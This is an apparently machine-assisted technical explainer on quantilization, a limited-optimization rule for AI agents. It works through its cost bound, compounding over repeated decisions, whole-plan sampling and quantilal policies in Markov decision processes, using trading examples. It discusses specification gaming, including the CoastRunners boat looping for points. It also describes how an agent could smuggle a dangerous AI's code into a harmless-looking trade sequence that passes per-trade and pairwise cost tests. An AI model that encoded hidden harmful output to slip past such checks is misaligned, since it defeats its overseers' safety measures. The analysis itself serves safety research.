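# Quantilization's safety guarantee under repeated decisions, subagent creation and poor base distributions

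## The quantilizer and its cost bound

A quantilizer is a rule for choosing an artificial agent's actions. The agent ranks its possible actions by how well they serve a stated goal, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. The fraction is a share of the total probability under a base distribution, γ, which often gives each action the probability that a person in the same position would take it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 and a human trader's habits as its γ trades roughly as that person does on the best day in a hundred, as judged by the stated goal.

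Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, described the rule in an online post and then in a paper for a 2016 workshop. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index page on a discussion forum, dates the post to 28 September 2015 and calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. The quantilizer is interesting as theory because it guarantees a limit on harm that the stated goal fails to count. Its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, and nobody has to know in advance which actions are harmful.

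### Goals that leave things out

The standard model of an ideal agent is an expected utility maximizer, which scores outcomes with a utility function and takes the action with the highest average score. This goes wrong when the function omits something people care about. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the workshop paper, gives Taylor's example of an agent tasked with winning money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. If the function counts only dollars, a trade that crashes the market ranks above one that doesn't if it earns one dollar more. The stated goal in such a case is a proxy utility, U. Any harm an action does that U doesn't count is the action's hidden cost, c.

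*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes several milder versions of this that have occurred in practice. Simulated creatures selected for walking speed evolved large legs and fell over. A program that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners by trial and error drove in a small circle to hit one boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. In ordinary play, a high score does go with good racing, and the correlation fails only at the extreme. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control.

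*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing an expected proxy reward will cause catastrophe unless the proxy takes an astronomical number of bits to specify. A policy that ignored the proxy would do better. The paper also shows that if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, even a proxy of modest length can raise performance above the present level. Weak optimization could therefore be useful, if we can define "weak".

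An older answer is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking the first action that clears some threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, lists satisficers and quantilizers together under limited optimization. But the quantilizer's rule includes a base distribution, γ, that separates ordinary actions from bizarre ones, and the satisficer's rule has no such term. A market-wrecking trade clears any profit threshold that an honest trade clears, so a satisficer could take either.

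### The definition, with ten actions

The quantilizer ranks the actions from highest U to lowest and adds up their base probabilities in that order until the total reaches q. Each action that fits wholly within this total gets its base probability divided by q. The action that would push the total past q gets the remaining probability, and all lower-ranked actions get zero.

Ties need a convention. Carey orders actions of equal utility arbitrarily. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) avoids the arbitrary step with a closed formula. Let M be the smallest value such that the base probability of U(a) > M is at most q. Then the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is:

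- γ(a)/q, if U(a) > M
- (γ(a)/q) · (q − γ(U > M)) / γ(U = M), if U(a) = M
- 0, if U(a) < M

Here γ(U > M) is the total base probability of all actions that score above M, and γ(U = M) is the total for actions that score exactly M. This convention reduces the probabilities of all actions tied at the threshold by the same proportion. The results below do not depend on how ties are handled.

At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution γ unchanged, so it imitates. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that picks the highest-rated action with nonzero probability under γ. Actions with zero probability under γ keep zero probability at every q.

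In an example with invented numbers, a trading program has ten possible trades. U is the profit in thousands of dollars, γ is how often a human trader would make each trade, and q is 0.2.

| Trade | U | γ | Q at q = 0.2 | Q/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 5 |
| C | 30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 |
| D | 25 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 3.33 |
| E | 20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 15 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
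| G | 10 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| I | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| J | −10 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Trades A, B and C have a combined base probability of 0.10. The other 0.10 of the quantilizer's 0.2 comes from D, which has a base probability of 0.15, so the quantilizer chooses D with probability 0.10/0.2 = 0.50. The quantilizer's expected profit is 33, about twice the human trader's 16.45. A maximizer would make trade A every time and earn 100.

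### Why the expected cost is at most 1/q times the base's

The whole argument rests on a ceiling for each action:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Each action above the threshold has probability γ(a)/q, the upper limit, and each action below it has probability zero. An action at the threshold gets the remaining probability, which is at most γ(a)/q because adding the action's full base probability brings the running total to at least q.

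MIRI's announcement illustrates the ceiling with an AI system whose goal is to reduce cancer. The system could succeed by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. If humans would adopt that plan once in a billion decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer adopts it at most once in ten million, however high its score under U.

Now let c be any hidden cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the ceiling by c(a) preserves the inequality, and summing over all actions gives

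Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a)

Under the cost bound, a q-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution γ. That is at most 10 times γ's expected cost for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The proof uses the proxy U only to rank actions, so the bound holds however wrong U is, even if an adversary designed it to rank the worst actions highest.

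No proof could give a smaller bound in general, because the quantilizer's expected cost reaches the bound when the harm is placed in the worst way. Suppose trade A sets off a crash that does 1,000 of hidden damage (a million dollars), and the other nine trades do none. The human trader's expected hidden cost is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the quantilizer's is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, five times as much. If the human trader's expected cost of 10 came from trade D instead, the quantilizer's would be 3.33 times as high, and if it came from trades E to J, the quantilizer's would be zero.

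The same construction applies to any agent. Let P be an arbitrary distribution over actions, and suppose its expected cost is at most t times that of the base distribution γ for every non-negative cost function c. Then P(a) ≤ t·γ(a) for every action a. To see why, suppose P(b) > t·γ(b) for some action b. If γ(b) > 0, set c(b) = 1/γ(b) and c = 0 for every other action. The base distribution's expected cost is then 1, while the agent's is P(b)/γ(b), which is more than t and so violates the bound. If γ(b) = 0, b can have any cost without adding to the base distribution's expected cost, so no finite t works.

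Guaranteeing a bound for every possible hidden cost is therefore equivalent to capping the ratio P(a)/γ(a) for every action. The largest such ratio is the agent's cost factor, the number by which hidden cost is multiplied in the worst case. A quantilizer's cost factor is 1/q whenever at least one action fits entirely within the top fraction, but it can be lower when there are few actions. At q = 0.001, for example, the trading program would always make trade A, and its cost factor would be 100 instead of 1,000.

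Carey applies this to other ways of combining imitation with optimization. When actions vary continuously, each single action has zero probability under γ, so any method that settles on one action has an unlimited cost factor. This includes methods that maximize a weighted sum of proxy utility and resemblance to human demonstrations. A quantilizer avoids the problem because it chooses at random from a region of actions.

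### The most proxy utility for a given cost factor

Many rules keep the cost factor at or below 1/q. Imitation, which samples directly from the base distribution, does so trivially because its factor is 1. Taylor's second result is that none of these rules achieves a higher expected U than the quantilizer.

If no action's probability may exceed its ceiling of γ(a)/q, the quantilizer achieves the highest possible expected U. It gives the best-rated action as much probability as its ceiling allows, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches 1. Any other allocation, unless it differs only in how it handles ties, gives probability to one action while a better-rated one is still below its ceiling. Moving a little probability from the worse action to the better one would then raise expected U.

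The quantilizer's advantage can be large. Consider a trading program that usually imitates the human but sometimes makes trade A outright. To stay within a cost factor of 5, it can make trade A outright about 4% of the time, for an expected profit of 19.8, compared with the quantilizer's 33. This program uses its whole risk allowance on trade A. The quantilizer makes trade A just as often overall, but also makes trades B and C five times as often as the human does. This doesn't increase the worst-case cost, because only one of the trades can carry the full harm.

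The same problem appears in financial mathematics. Conditional value at risk is the expected return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (2021) gives its equivalent form as a worst-case expectation over all reweightings that multiply no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. The solution multiplies the probability of outcomes beyond the quantile by 1/α and gives the rest zero weight. For a finite list of outcomes, *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (2026) caps each new probability at the original divided by α, which is the quantilizer's ceiling in different notation. Finance uses the reweighting to evaluate a gamble pessimistically, so it shifts probability toward bad outcomes, whereas a quantilizer shifts probability toward actions that U rates highly and then takes one of them.

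Operators can use the two theorems to find the best guaranteed value of U minus c when they know only that the base distribution's expected hidden cost is at most k. A q-quantilizer multiplies that cost by at most 1/q, so it guarantees its expected U minus k/q. Carey's restatement of Taylor's results implies that no other kind of rule can guarantee more than the best-chosen quantilizer. The best q depends on k. For the ten trades, the guarantee peaks at 23.4 with q = 0.25 when k = 2. When k = 10, it peaks at 7.9 with q = 0.8, which is barely better than copying the human.

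### A limit relative to the base

The bound limits a quantilizer's expected cost only relative to that of the base distribution, so whether the quantilizer is safe depends on the base distribution's expected cost. The table compares three rules when trade A carries all the hidden cost, first with a crash that does 200 of damage and then with the crash that does 1,000.

| Rule | Expected profit | Chance of trade A | Net value, crash of 200 | Net value, crash of 1,000 |
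|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 16.45 | 0.01 | 14.45 | 6.45 |
| Quantilizer (q = 0.2) | 33 | 0.05 | 23 | −17 |
| Maximizer | 100 | 1 | −100 | −900 |

The quantilizer outperforms both the maximizer and the human trader when the crash is smaller. When the crash is larger, it does far less damage than the maximizer, but the operators would have been better off copying the human trader. The cost bound holds for both crash sizes.

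The bound also applies to catastrophes. Let c be 1 if an action leads to a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so that expected cost is the probability of catastrophe. If humans cause a catastrophe in one in a million such decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so in at most one in ten thousand. If the human rate is one in a hundred, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the bound to choose q. The method is to estimate the average error under a trusted distribution and divide it by the expected error one is willing to accept. An estimate of 2 and a tolerance of 10 give q = 0.2, as in the example. The essay then asks where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate the error, and it warns that people will be tempted to adjust q. The arithmetic alone seems to me to support that worry. Lowering q from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the trading program's expected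 profit from 33 to 52 and its cost factor from 5 to 20, but the operators see only the change in profit.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof uses little, but each condition matters.

- The agent samples from γ exactly. Carey points out that real quantilizers have only samples from the base distribution, such as recorded demonstrations. If a learned model of human behavior gives some action ten times its true probability, the ceiling on that action is ten times too high as well.
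- The hidden cost depends only on the action, so that c(a) is the same number whoever takes action a. This is less innocent than it looks. A human who opens a risky position may think better of it an hour later, while a program may press on, and then the same opening trade has a different expected cost in the program's hands.
- The hidden cost is never negative. Without this, multiplying the ceiling by c(a) can reverse the inequality. If the effects that U omits can be good as well as bad, without limit in either direction, Carey proves that only exact imitation of γ keeps any guarantee.
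- The base distribution has a low expected cost. The inequality is true for every γ, but a multiple of a large number is no comfort.
- The agent chooses once. The factor 1/q applies to a single draw from γ, and a trading program that draws afresh every minute can multiply one factor by the next.

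## Repeated choices: how the cost factor multiplies

A trading program that decides every minute can apply the quantilizer's rule in two ways. In stepwise quantilization, it ranks the available trades each minute and draws one from the top fraction q. In whole-plan quantilization, it ranks complete sequences of trades by total proxy utility and draws one sequence from the top fraction q. MIRI reported Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games", and the problem comes from the stepwise method. A language model that writes a text block by block, keeping the best-scoring candidate for each block, also selects stepwise.

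The arithmetic is simplest when the n choices are independent. Nothing the agent does in one round changes its options or payoffs in another, and the base distribution over sequences is what results from sampling γ afresh each round. (A trade that moves the next minute's price breaks this assumption, and so does a γ that someone rebuilds from the program's earlier output.) The base probability of a sequence is then the product of the base probabilities of its actions. Stepwise quantilization gives each action at most γ(a)/q, so for a whole sequence

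Q(a₁)·Q(a₂)···Q(aₙ) ≤ (1/q)ⁿ · γ(a₁)·γ(a₂)···γ(aₙ)

The two sides are equal whenever every action in the sequence lies entirely within the top fraction, so the joint cost factor can reach (1/q)ⁿ. At q = 0.2, that is 25 for two choices, 3,125 for five and almost ten million for ten.

In the earlier example with ten trades, the human trader makes trade A with probability 0.01, so the probability that he makes it twice in a row is 1 in 10,000. For the stepwise quantilizer, which makes it with probability 0.05 each time, the probability is 1 in 400. If the market can absorb one such trade but crashes after two, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost over two decisions is 25 times the human's.

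Whole-plan quantilization avoids the multiplication because the proof of the cost bound works for any kind of action. A sequence of trades can count as a single action with its own base probability and hidden cost, so the bound of 1/q holds for any number of rounds, whether or not the rounds are independent. In the example, the program picks trade A both times in 1 of every 2,000 pairs, five times as often as the human does. Carey sets up multi-step tasks such as video games this way. The quantilizer chooses among policies instead of single actions, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and the proxy utility and the hidden part are both totals over a whole episode.

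The stepwise bound quickly becomes vacuous. Suppose the human causes a catastrophe in one sequence in a million. At q = 0.2, the bound on the program's probability of catastrophe is 0.39 after eight choices and exceeds 1 after nine. At q = 0.01, it reaches 1 after three choices.

### Two games on the unit interval

Taylor's example has two games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base distribution γ is uniform, so a player who samples from it has an expected total utility of 1. The quantilizer uses q = 0.125.

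Stepwise quantilization picks each number uniformly from the top eighth of the interval, so the pair always falls in the square [0.875, 1]². The square has an area of 1/64, so a pair drawn from the base distribution falls in it with probability 1/64, and the cost factor is 64. The expected total is 2 × 0.9375 = 1.875.

Whole-plan quantilization picks uniformly from the best eighth of all pairs, so its cost factor is 8. The best eighth are the pairs that sum to at least 1.5, which form a triangle in the corner of the unit square with two sides of length 0.5 and an area of 1/8. Each number in a chosen pair averages about 0.833, so the expected total is about 1.667.

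The small square lies inside the triangle. If all the hidden cost falls on pairs in the square, the expected cost of stepwise quantilization is 64 times that of the base distribution. For whole-plan quantilization the factor is 8, because it picks a pair in the square one time in eight.

At the same q, the stepwise method has the higher score but eight times the cost factor. An operator who looked only at scores would prefer it despite the larger factor. To compare the methods at an equal factor of 8, we have to raise the stepwise q to √(1/8), or about 0.354, which lowers its expected total to about 1.646.

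| Rule | Expected total | Cost factor |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1.000 | 1 |
| Stepwise, q = 0.354 | 1.646 | 8 |
| Whole-plan, q = 0.125 | 1.667 | 8 |
| Stepwise, q = 0.125 | 1.875 | 64 |
| Whole-plan, q = 0.0156 | 1.882 | 64 |

Taylor's optimality theorem, restated in the 2019 post *When to use quantilization*, implies that whole-plan quantilization does at least as well as stepwise quantilization at every cost factor. The theorem covers every way of choosing two numbers that keeps the cost factor at or below 8, including stepwise quantilization at q = 0.354.

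The difference is small in Taylor's games but larger for the ten trades, where one rare trade pays far more than the rest. Over two decisions, the human trader's expected profit is 32.9. With a total cost factor of 5, the stepwise program can quantilize each decision at q = 0.447, for an expected profit of 52.7, while the whole-plan program's expected profit is 58.3. Any pair that includes trade A outranks every pair that doesn't, even if the other trade loses money. The whole-plan program therefore makes trade A at least once in about 10% of pairs and chooses the other trade almost at random. The stepwise program makes trade A in about 4% of pairs, because it has to use the same q for both decisions.

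*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a 2023 essay on how to set q, calls sampling an entire sequence of actions at once "obviously impractical", partly because an agent has to react to its surroundings. A policy already includes those reactions, but good policies are still hard to generate in one piece. The essay proposes drawing actions one at a time, each from the distribution over whole sequences conditional on the actions before it.

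In Taylor's games, the program first draws x from the upper half of the interval with density 8(x − 0.5), so higher numbers are more likely. It then draws y uniformly from the numbers between 1.5 − x and 1. If x is 0.6, y must come from the top tenth of the interval. If x is 1, y can come from anywhere in the top half. The first draw's density ratio is 8(x − 0.5) and the second's is 1/(x − 0.5), so their product is 8 for every pair. A higher x uses more of the allowance, so the choice of y is less selective.

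The essay adds that this will look like quantilizing each action separately when the actions influence the cost independently. That may be true of the distribution the essay constructs, which starts from uncertainty about the true utility function, but not of an ordinary whole-plan quantilizer, which ranks pairs by their total proxy utility and ignores how each action contributes to the hidden cost. In Taylor's games, its draw of y depends on x whatever the cost function is.

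Making the first draw also requires knowing what can follow it. The density 8(x − 0.5) comes from measuring how many good pairs begin with each x, which is easy for a triangle. With ten possible trades and a hundred decisions, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, too many to check one by one. If profits simply add up, a program can still calculate the probabilities because it only has to track the running total. Otherwise, it must estimate how likely each beginning is to lead to a good sequence. Errors in those estimates change the probabilities of whole plans, and therefore the cost factor.

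### A fixed budget over many choices

Suppose the operators will accept a total cost factor of t over n independent choices. Stepwise quantilization then has to use

q = t^(−1/n)

for each choice. For a total of 100, this gives q = 0.1 for two choices, 0.63 for ten, about 0.955 for a hundred and 0.995 for a thousand. At q = 0.955 the agent comes close to imitation. All it does is leave out the worst 4.5% of what the human would have done. The trading program would give up trade J, the one that loses money, and a small part of trade I, and its expected profit per trade would rise from 16.45 to 17.64.

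In a hundred rounds of Taylor's number game, the stepwise method gains little from the budget. The expected total is 50 under the base distribution and 52.25 under stepwise quantilization at q = 0.955. More rounds hardly help, because the gain per round is (1 − q)/2, and 1 − q shrinks roughly as ln(t)/n. With t = 100, the total gain over the base distribution stays below ln(100)/2, or about 2.3, for any number of rounds.

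Whole-plan quantilization with the same factor of 100 draws from the best 1% of complete runs. These average about 2.67 standard deviations above the human mean, and the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The expected total for a hundred rounds is about 57.7, which is 7.7 above the human mean. For ten thousand rounds, the gain is about 77. The advantage of choosing whole plans is therefore very small with two games but keeps growing with the length of the task.

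Still, 57.7 is far below the 100 that a maximizer would get. An answer on the forum page *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* points out that a chain of a hundred 99th-percentile actions is not a 99th-percentile policy. In the number game, the chain would total at least 99, whereas a run at the 99th percentile totals about 57. The answer accepts that the chain loses the quantilizer's guarantee but doesn't reject it for that reason. Curing cancer would require an AI to do something outside the normal human range, which a rule that permits only likely behavior would prevent. The answer suggests that moderation in each action may have other benefits, but it gives no bound to replace the lost guarantee.

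There is reason to doubt that any such bound is possible without giving up optimization power. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* relates −log q to a measure of optimization power, the number of times an agent can halve the space of possibilities it searches. A whole-plan quantilizer at q = 0.01 makes between six and seven halvings for the entire plan, while a stepwise quantilizer at q = 0.5 makes one per choice, or a hundred over a hundred choices. The base-2 logarithm of the worst-case cost factor equals the number of halvings, so when the hidden cost may take any form, each extra halving the stepwise method makes also doubles its worst-case cost factor.

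The worst case requires an unlucky placement of the harm, but an ordinary threshold can also turn a negligible risk into a near certainty. This can happen without an adversary when the harm increases with the same total that the proxy rewards. Suppose that a total above 70 causes a crash in the hundred-round number game. The base distribution exceeds 70 less than once in a trillion runs. Stepwise quantilization at q = 0.5, which draws from the upper half of the interval each round, averages 75 and exceeds 70 in more than 99.9% of runs. This raises the probability of a crash by a factor of more than 10¹², which is still far below the theoretical limit of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

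### When the harm adds up

The multiplication disappears if the hidden cost is additive, which means that it is a sum of separate costs, one for each decision:

c(a₁, …, aₙ) = c₁(a₁) + … + cₙ(aₙ)

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so each decision can use its own one-round cost bound. Writing E_Q for the expected value under stepwise quantilization and E_γ for that under the base distribution,

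E_Q[c] = Σ E_Q[cᵢ(aᵢ)] ≤ Σ (1/q) · E_γ[cᵢ(aᵢ)] = (1/q) · E_γ[c]

The total cost grows with the number of decisions, as the human's does, but the total cost factor stays at 1/q. If each trade costs other investors a little and the damage from one trade doesn't affect the damage from the next, a program that quantilizes each trade at q = 0.2 does at most five times the human's damage over a year.

Catastrophes fit this case if a single decision can cause one. The probability of at least one catastrophe is then at most the sum of the probabilities for each decision. With a human rate of one in a million per decision and q = 0.01, the risk over a hundred decisions is at most 100 × 100 × 0.000001, or 1%. The bound reaches 100%, and so guarantees nothing, at 10,000 decisions, compared with three decisions without additivity.

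Additivity also reverses the ranking of the two methods, so an operator who knew that costs were additive would have no reason to quantilize whole plans. A bound that holds for every additive cost requires a separate cap on each round's probabilities, since all the harm might come from one action in one round. Stepwise quantilization achieves the best total under these caps because it gives each round's best actions as much probability as the cap allows. In Taylor's two games, whole-plan quantilization at q = 0.125 makes numbers close to 1 up to four times as likely as the base distribution does, so its cost factor for additive costs is 4, with an expected total of 1.667. Stepwise quantilization at q = 0.25 has the same additive factor and an expected total of 1.75.

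### A million harmless trades

Taylor warns against assuming additivity with an example where no single decision is harmful. A trading program buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base distribution γ gives each option a probability of one half. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1 in a file. After a million minutes, or nearly two years, that computer runs the file as a program.

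Now suppose the trading program sells only in the minutes that correspond to 1s in the source code of a dangerous AI. The file then contains that code, and the other computer runs it. Each trade has a base probability of one half and the program makes it with certainty, so each ratio is 2. Anyone who assumes additive costs will conclude that the trading program is at most twice as costly as random trading. But the ratio for the whole sequence is 2 to the power of one million, a number with about 301,000 digits. The harm comes entirely from the pattern of trades, so assigning a cost to each trade can't capture it.

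The failure of the additive test is even clearer if the trading program flips one fair coin at the start. On heads it writes the dangerous code, and on tails it writes the same code with every 0 and 1 exchanged. In any given minute it buys with probability one half, exactly as the base distribution does, so its cost factor for additive costs is 1. By that measure it is as safe as imitating the base distribution, even though it starts the dangerous AI half the time.

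Taylor adds that independent quantilization would not lead to this outcome. A quantilizer that treats each minute separately ranks the two options by what they earn in that minute. At q = 0.5 it always takes the more profitable one, so the file becomes a record of which side of the trade paid better. The quantilizer is 2 to the power of one million times as likely as the base distribution to produce that string, but the string is dangerous only if market prices happen to encode a dangerous program. The example refutes the assumption of additive costs, but it doesn't show that stepwise quantilization will find the harmful pattern.

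Something would have to make the harmful sequence the highly rated one. In the crash with the threshold of 70, the proxy utility did this. Another person could also do it, since someone able to decide which side of the trade pays better each minute could dictate the file bit by bit, and the quantilizer would write it out. Without either of these, the large cost factor measures a risk that may never materialize, which fits Taylor's intuition that independent quantilization is usually not dangerous.

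Taylor left open whether a condition on costs could make that intuition precise. Ideally, the condition would permit independent quantilization and forbid the program with the hidden code. Requiring the bound to hold for every possible cost is too strict, because it rules out stepwise quantilization over long sequences, but requiring it only for additive costs would allow that program.

### Costs that depend on a few decisions at a time

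One condition between the two extremes limits how many decisions can combine to cause harm. Suppose the hidden cost is a sum of non-negative terms, and each term depends on a group of at most k decisions. The groups can overlap, and their members need not be adjacent. For independent games under stepwise quantilization, the probability of any particular combination of actions within a group G of k decisions satisfies

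Π Q(aᵢ) ≤ (1/q)ᵏ · Π γ(aᵢ), with i running over the members of G

A smaller group has a smaller factor. Multiplying by the group's cost and adding up over all combinations and all groups gives

E_Q[c] ≤ (1/q)ᵏ · E_γ[c]

The factor no longer depends on the number of rounds n. Setting k = 1 gives the additive case, and k = n gives the unrestricted one. The factor can't be lower in general, because all the harm might come from one group of k highly rated actions.

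Some plausible costs have this form with a small k. Suppose a program only buys, and the harm to the market grows with the square of the total amount bought. The square expands into a sum of products of two purchases, none of them negative, so k is 2. At q = 0.2, the program's expected hidden cost is at most 25 times the human's, however many purchases it makes. If the program also sells, with sales counted as negative purchases, some of the products are negative and the argument fails. A crash that occurs only when the total passes a threshold can depend on all the purchases at once, in which case k is n again.

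Knowing k can help more than a better method of selection. For a total cost factor of 100, the stepwise q can be as low as 100^(−1/k), which is 0.1 for k = 2 and about 0.4 for k = 5. Over a hundred rounds of the number game, these values give expected totals of 95 and about 80. With no restriction on the cost, the expected totals for the same factor were 52.25 stepwise and about 57.7 with whole plans. But the operators have to know k. If they set q = 0.1 because they believe harm comes from pairs, and it actually comes from groups of four, the cost factor is 10,000 instead of 100.

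The condition resolves only half of Taylor's question. It permits independent quantilization with a finite factor for any number of rounds, but an arbitrary agent can pass it as a test and still write the hidden code. The agent with the single coin fails a strict test of pairs, since it makes some pairs of trades twice as likely as the base distribution does. A more careful agent can pass by using a standard construction that stretches 20 coin flips into a million bits, with every bit fair and every two bits independent. Of the 2²⁰ possible strings, the one produced by 20 tails is all zeros. If the agent then reverses the bits wherever the dangerous code has a 1, that string becomes the code, and the bits remain fair and pairwise independent. This agent matches the base distribution exactly on every trade and every pair of trades, so its factor for k = 2 is 1. It writes the dangerous code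 about once in a million runs, while random trading would do so about once in 10 to the power of 301,030. An agent's good record on small groups is therefore no evidence about harm that depends on the whole sequence, and the bound of (1/q)ᵏ protects the operators only if the harm comes from groups of at most k decisions.

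## Limiting cost over a whole course of action

Additive cost keeps stepwise quantilization safe in independent games, where nothing the agent does in one round affects another. In most courses of action, though, earlier decisions affect later costs. A trader who borrows today starts tomorrow in debt, and tomorrow's losses depend on how much they owe. The total harm may still be a sum of daily costs, but each day's cost depends on the trader's situation, and therefore on every earlier decision.

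Suppose a bad situation arises at step t only after t particular actions in a row, and the proxy utility U ranks each of them near the top. Stepwise quantilization can make each action 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so it can make the bad situation (1/q)ᵗ times as likely. This is true even if the total cost is a sum over steps, because the factor applies to a single term of the sum.

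Whole-plan quantilization still has a cost factor of 1/q here. But it protects against every harm that any sequence of actions could cause, and much of that protection is unnecessary if the harm is a sum over situations. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, found a rule that uses the sum. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) gives an efficient way to calculate it.

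### States and how often an agent visits them

The setting is a finite Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions that affect later decisions. It has these parts:

- a finite set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a finite set of actions
- transition probabilities T(t | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state t
- a reward R(s), the proxy utility the agent earns for each step it spends in state s
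- a discount factor λ, at least 0 and less than 1, by which each step counts λ times as much as the one before

The proxy utility of a whole run is the discounted sum of its rewards, multiplied by 1 − λ so that the weights add up to 1. A reference policy, γ(a | s), replaces the single base distribution and gives the probability that a human in state s would take action a.

Every policy π then has a visit frequency for each state:

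Z_π(s) = (1 − λ) · Σ λⁿ · Pr(the agent is in state s at step n), with n = 0, 1, 2, …

If the process stopped after each step with probability 1 − λ, Z_π(s) would be the probability that it stopped in s. These frequencies add up to 1, and the expected proxy utility of π is the sum of Z_π(s)·R(s) over all states.

### A game against the worst penalty

The hidden cost has the same form as the reward. The agent incurs a nonnegative penalty P(s) for each step it spends in state s, so the expected hidden cost of a policy π is the sum of Z_π(s)·P(s) over all states. The operators don't know P, only that the reference policy's expected hidden cost is at most some number η.

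Kosoy treats the choice of policy as a zero-sum game. The agent picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary picks the penalty that hurts this policy most, subject to the limit that the penalty costs the reference policy no more than η. A policy that does best against this adversary is "quantilal". Proposition 1 of Kosoy's analysis identifies these policies exactly. They are the ones that maximize

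Σ Z_π(s)·R(s) − η · max Z_π(s)/Z_γ(s)

where the maximum runs over all states that π visits. In words, the agent gets its expected proxy utility minus η times its visit ratio, the largest factor by which it visits any state more often than the reference policy does.

The proof is the same as for the original cost bound, with states in place of actions. The agent's expected penalty is at most η times its highest visit ratio, and the adversary can reach this limit by putting the whole penalty on the state with that ratio.

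If the agent could visit states at any frequencies, the best choice would be ordinary quantilization over states, with the reference policy's visit frequencies as the base distribution. But an agent can only reach a state through other states, which limits the frequencies it can achieve, so in general no simple "top fraction" rule describes the solution.

Even so, some quantilal policy is always Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and the step number, not on the rest of the history. Averaging any history-dependent policy's action probabilities over all the histories that lead to state s at step n gives a Markov policy that visits each state at each step exactly as often as the original. With the geometric discount used here, a second averaging removes the dependence on the step number too, making the policy stationary.

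Ordinary optimal policies have the same two properties and can also be deterministic, whereas a quantilal policy often has to randomize, for the same reason that a quantilizer does. For a fixed stationary reference policy, a quantilal policy's guaranteed value converges as λ approaches 1, so the guarantee remains stable as the agent becomes extremely patient.

Kosoy first showed that an algorithm can approximate a quantilal policy in polynomial time, which means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The later essay replaces the approximation with an exact solution. Its unknowns are the frequencies φ(s, a) with which the agent is in state s and takes action a, together with the guaranteed value V. Kosoy maximizes V under linear constraints. The frequencies must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the flow into each state must match the flow out:

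Σ φ(t, a) = (1 − λ)·(chance of starting in t) + λ · Σ T(t | s, a)·φ(s, a)

Here the left-hand sum runs over the actions in t, and the right-hand sum runs over all states and actions. For each state s that the reference policy visits, V may not exceed the expected proxy utility minus η·Z_π(s)/Z_γ(s), the value that remains if the adversary penalizes only s. Dividing φ(s, a) by the sum of φ over all actions in s then gives the probability of action a in that state. This is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely, so quantilizing in a known process of this kind is not fundamentally harder than optimizing in it.

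### Three levels of debt

An invented example shows the difference between limiting actions and limiting visits. Each day, a trader has no debt, moderate debt or heavy debt, and makes an extra profit of $0, $10,000 or $20,000 respectively. Borrowing raises the debt by one level unless it is already heavy, in which case it stays heavy. Repaying clears the debt. The human trader borrows with probability 0.1 in every state, λ is 0.9, and the trader starts without debt.

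The human's visit frequencies are 0.91 for no debt, 0.0819 for moderate debt and 0.0081 for heavy debt. The frequency for heavy debt is (0.9 × 0.1)² because reaching heavy debt requires two loans in a row.

Stepwise quantilization at q = 0.2 ranks the two actions by the next day's profit, so it always ranks borrowing first and raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.5. No action is more than five times as likely as under the reference policy, but the program spends 0.2025 of its discounted time in heavy debt, 25 times the human's share.

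Suppose the operators know that the human's expected hidden cost is at most 0.5, or 500 dollars a day. One solution of the linear program for η = 0.5 is to always borrow when there is no debt and otherwise borrow with probability 0.1, as the human does. Under this policy, moderate and heavy debt occur about 5.5 times as often as they do under the human's. The table compares its guaranteed value (profit minus the worst possible hidden cost) with those of the alternatives.

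| Policy | Time in heavy debt | Expected profit | Visit ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human trader | 0.008 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stepwise, q = 0.2 | 0.203 | 6.5 | 25 | −6.0 |
| Quantilal, η = 0.5 | 0.045 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Maximizer | 0.810 | 17.1 | 100 | −32.9 |

The quantilal policy earns about a sixth less profit than the stepwise program but cuts the visit ratio from 25 to 5.5. The stepwise program would need q = 0.43 to match that visit ratio, and its expected profit would then be only 2.6.

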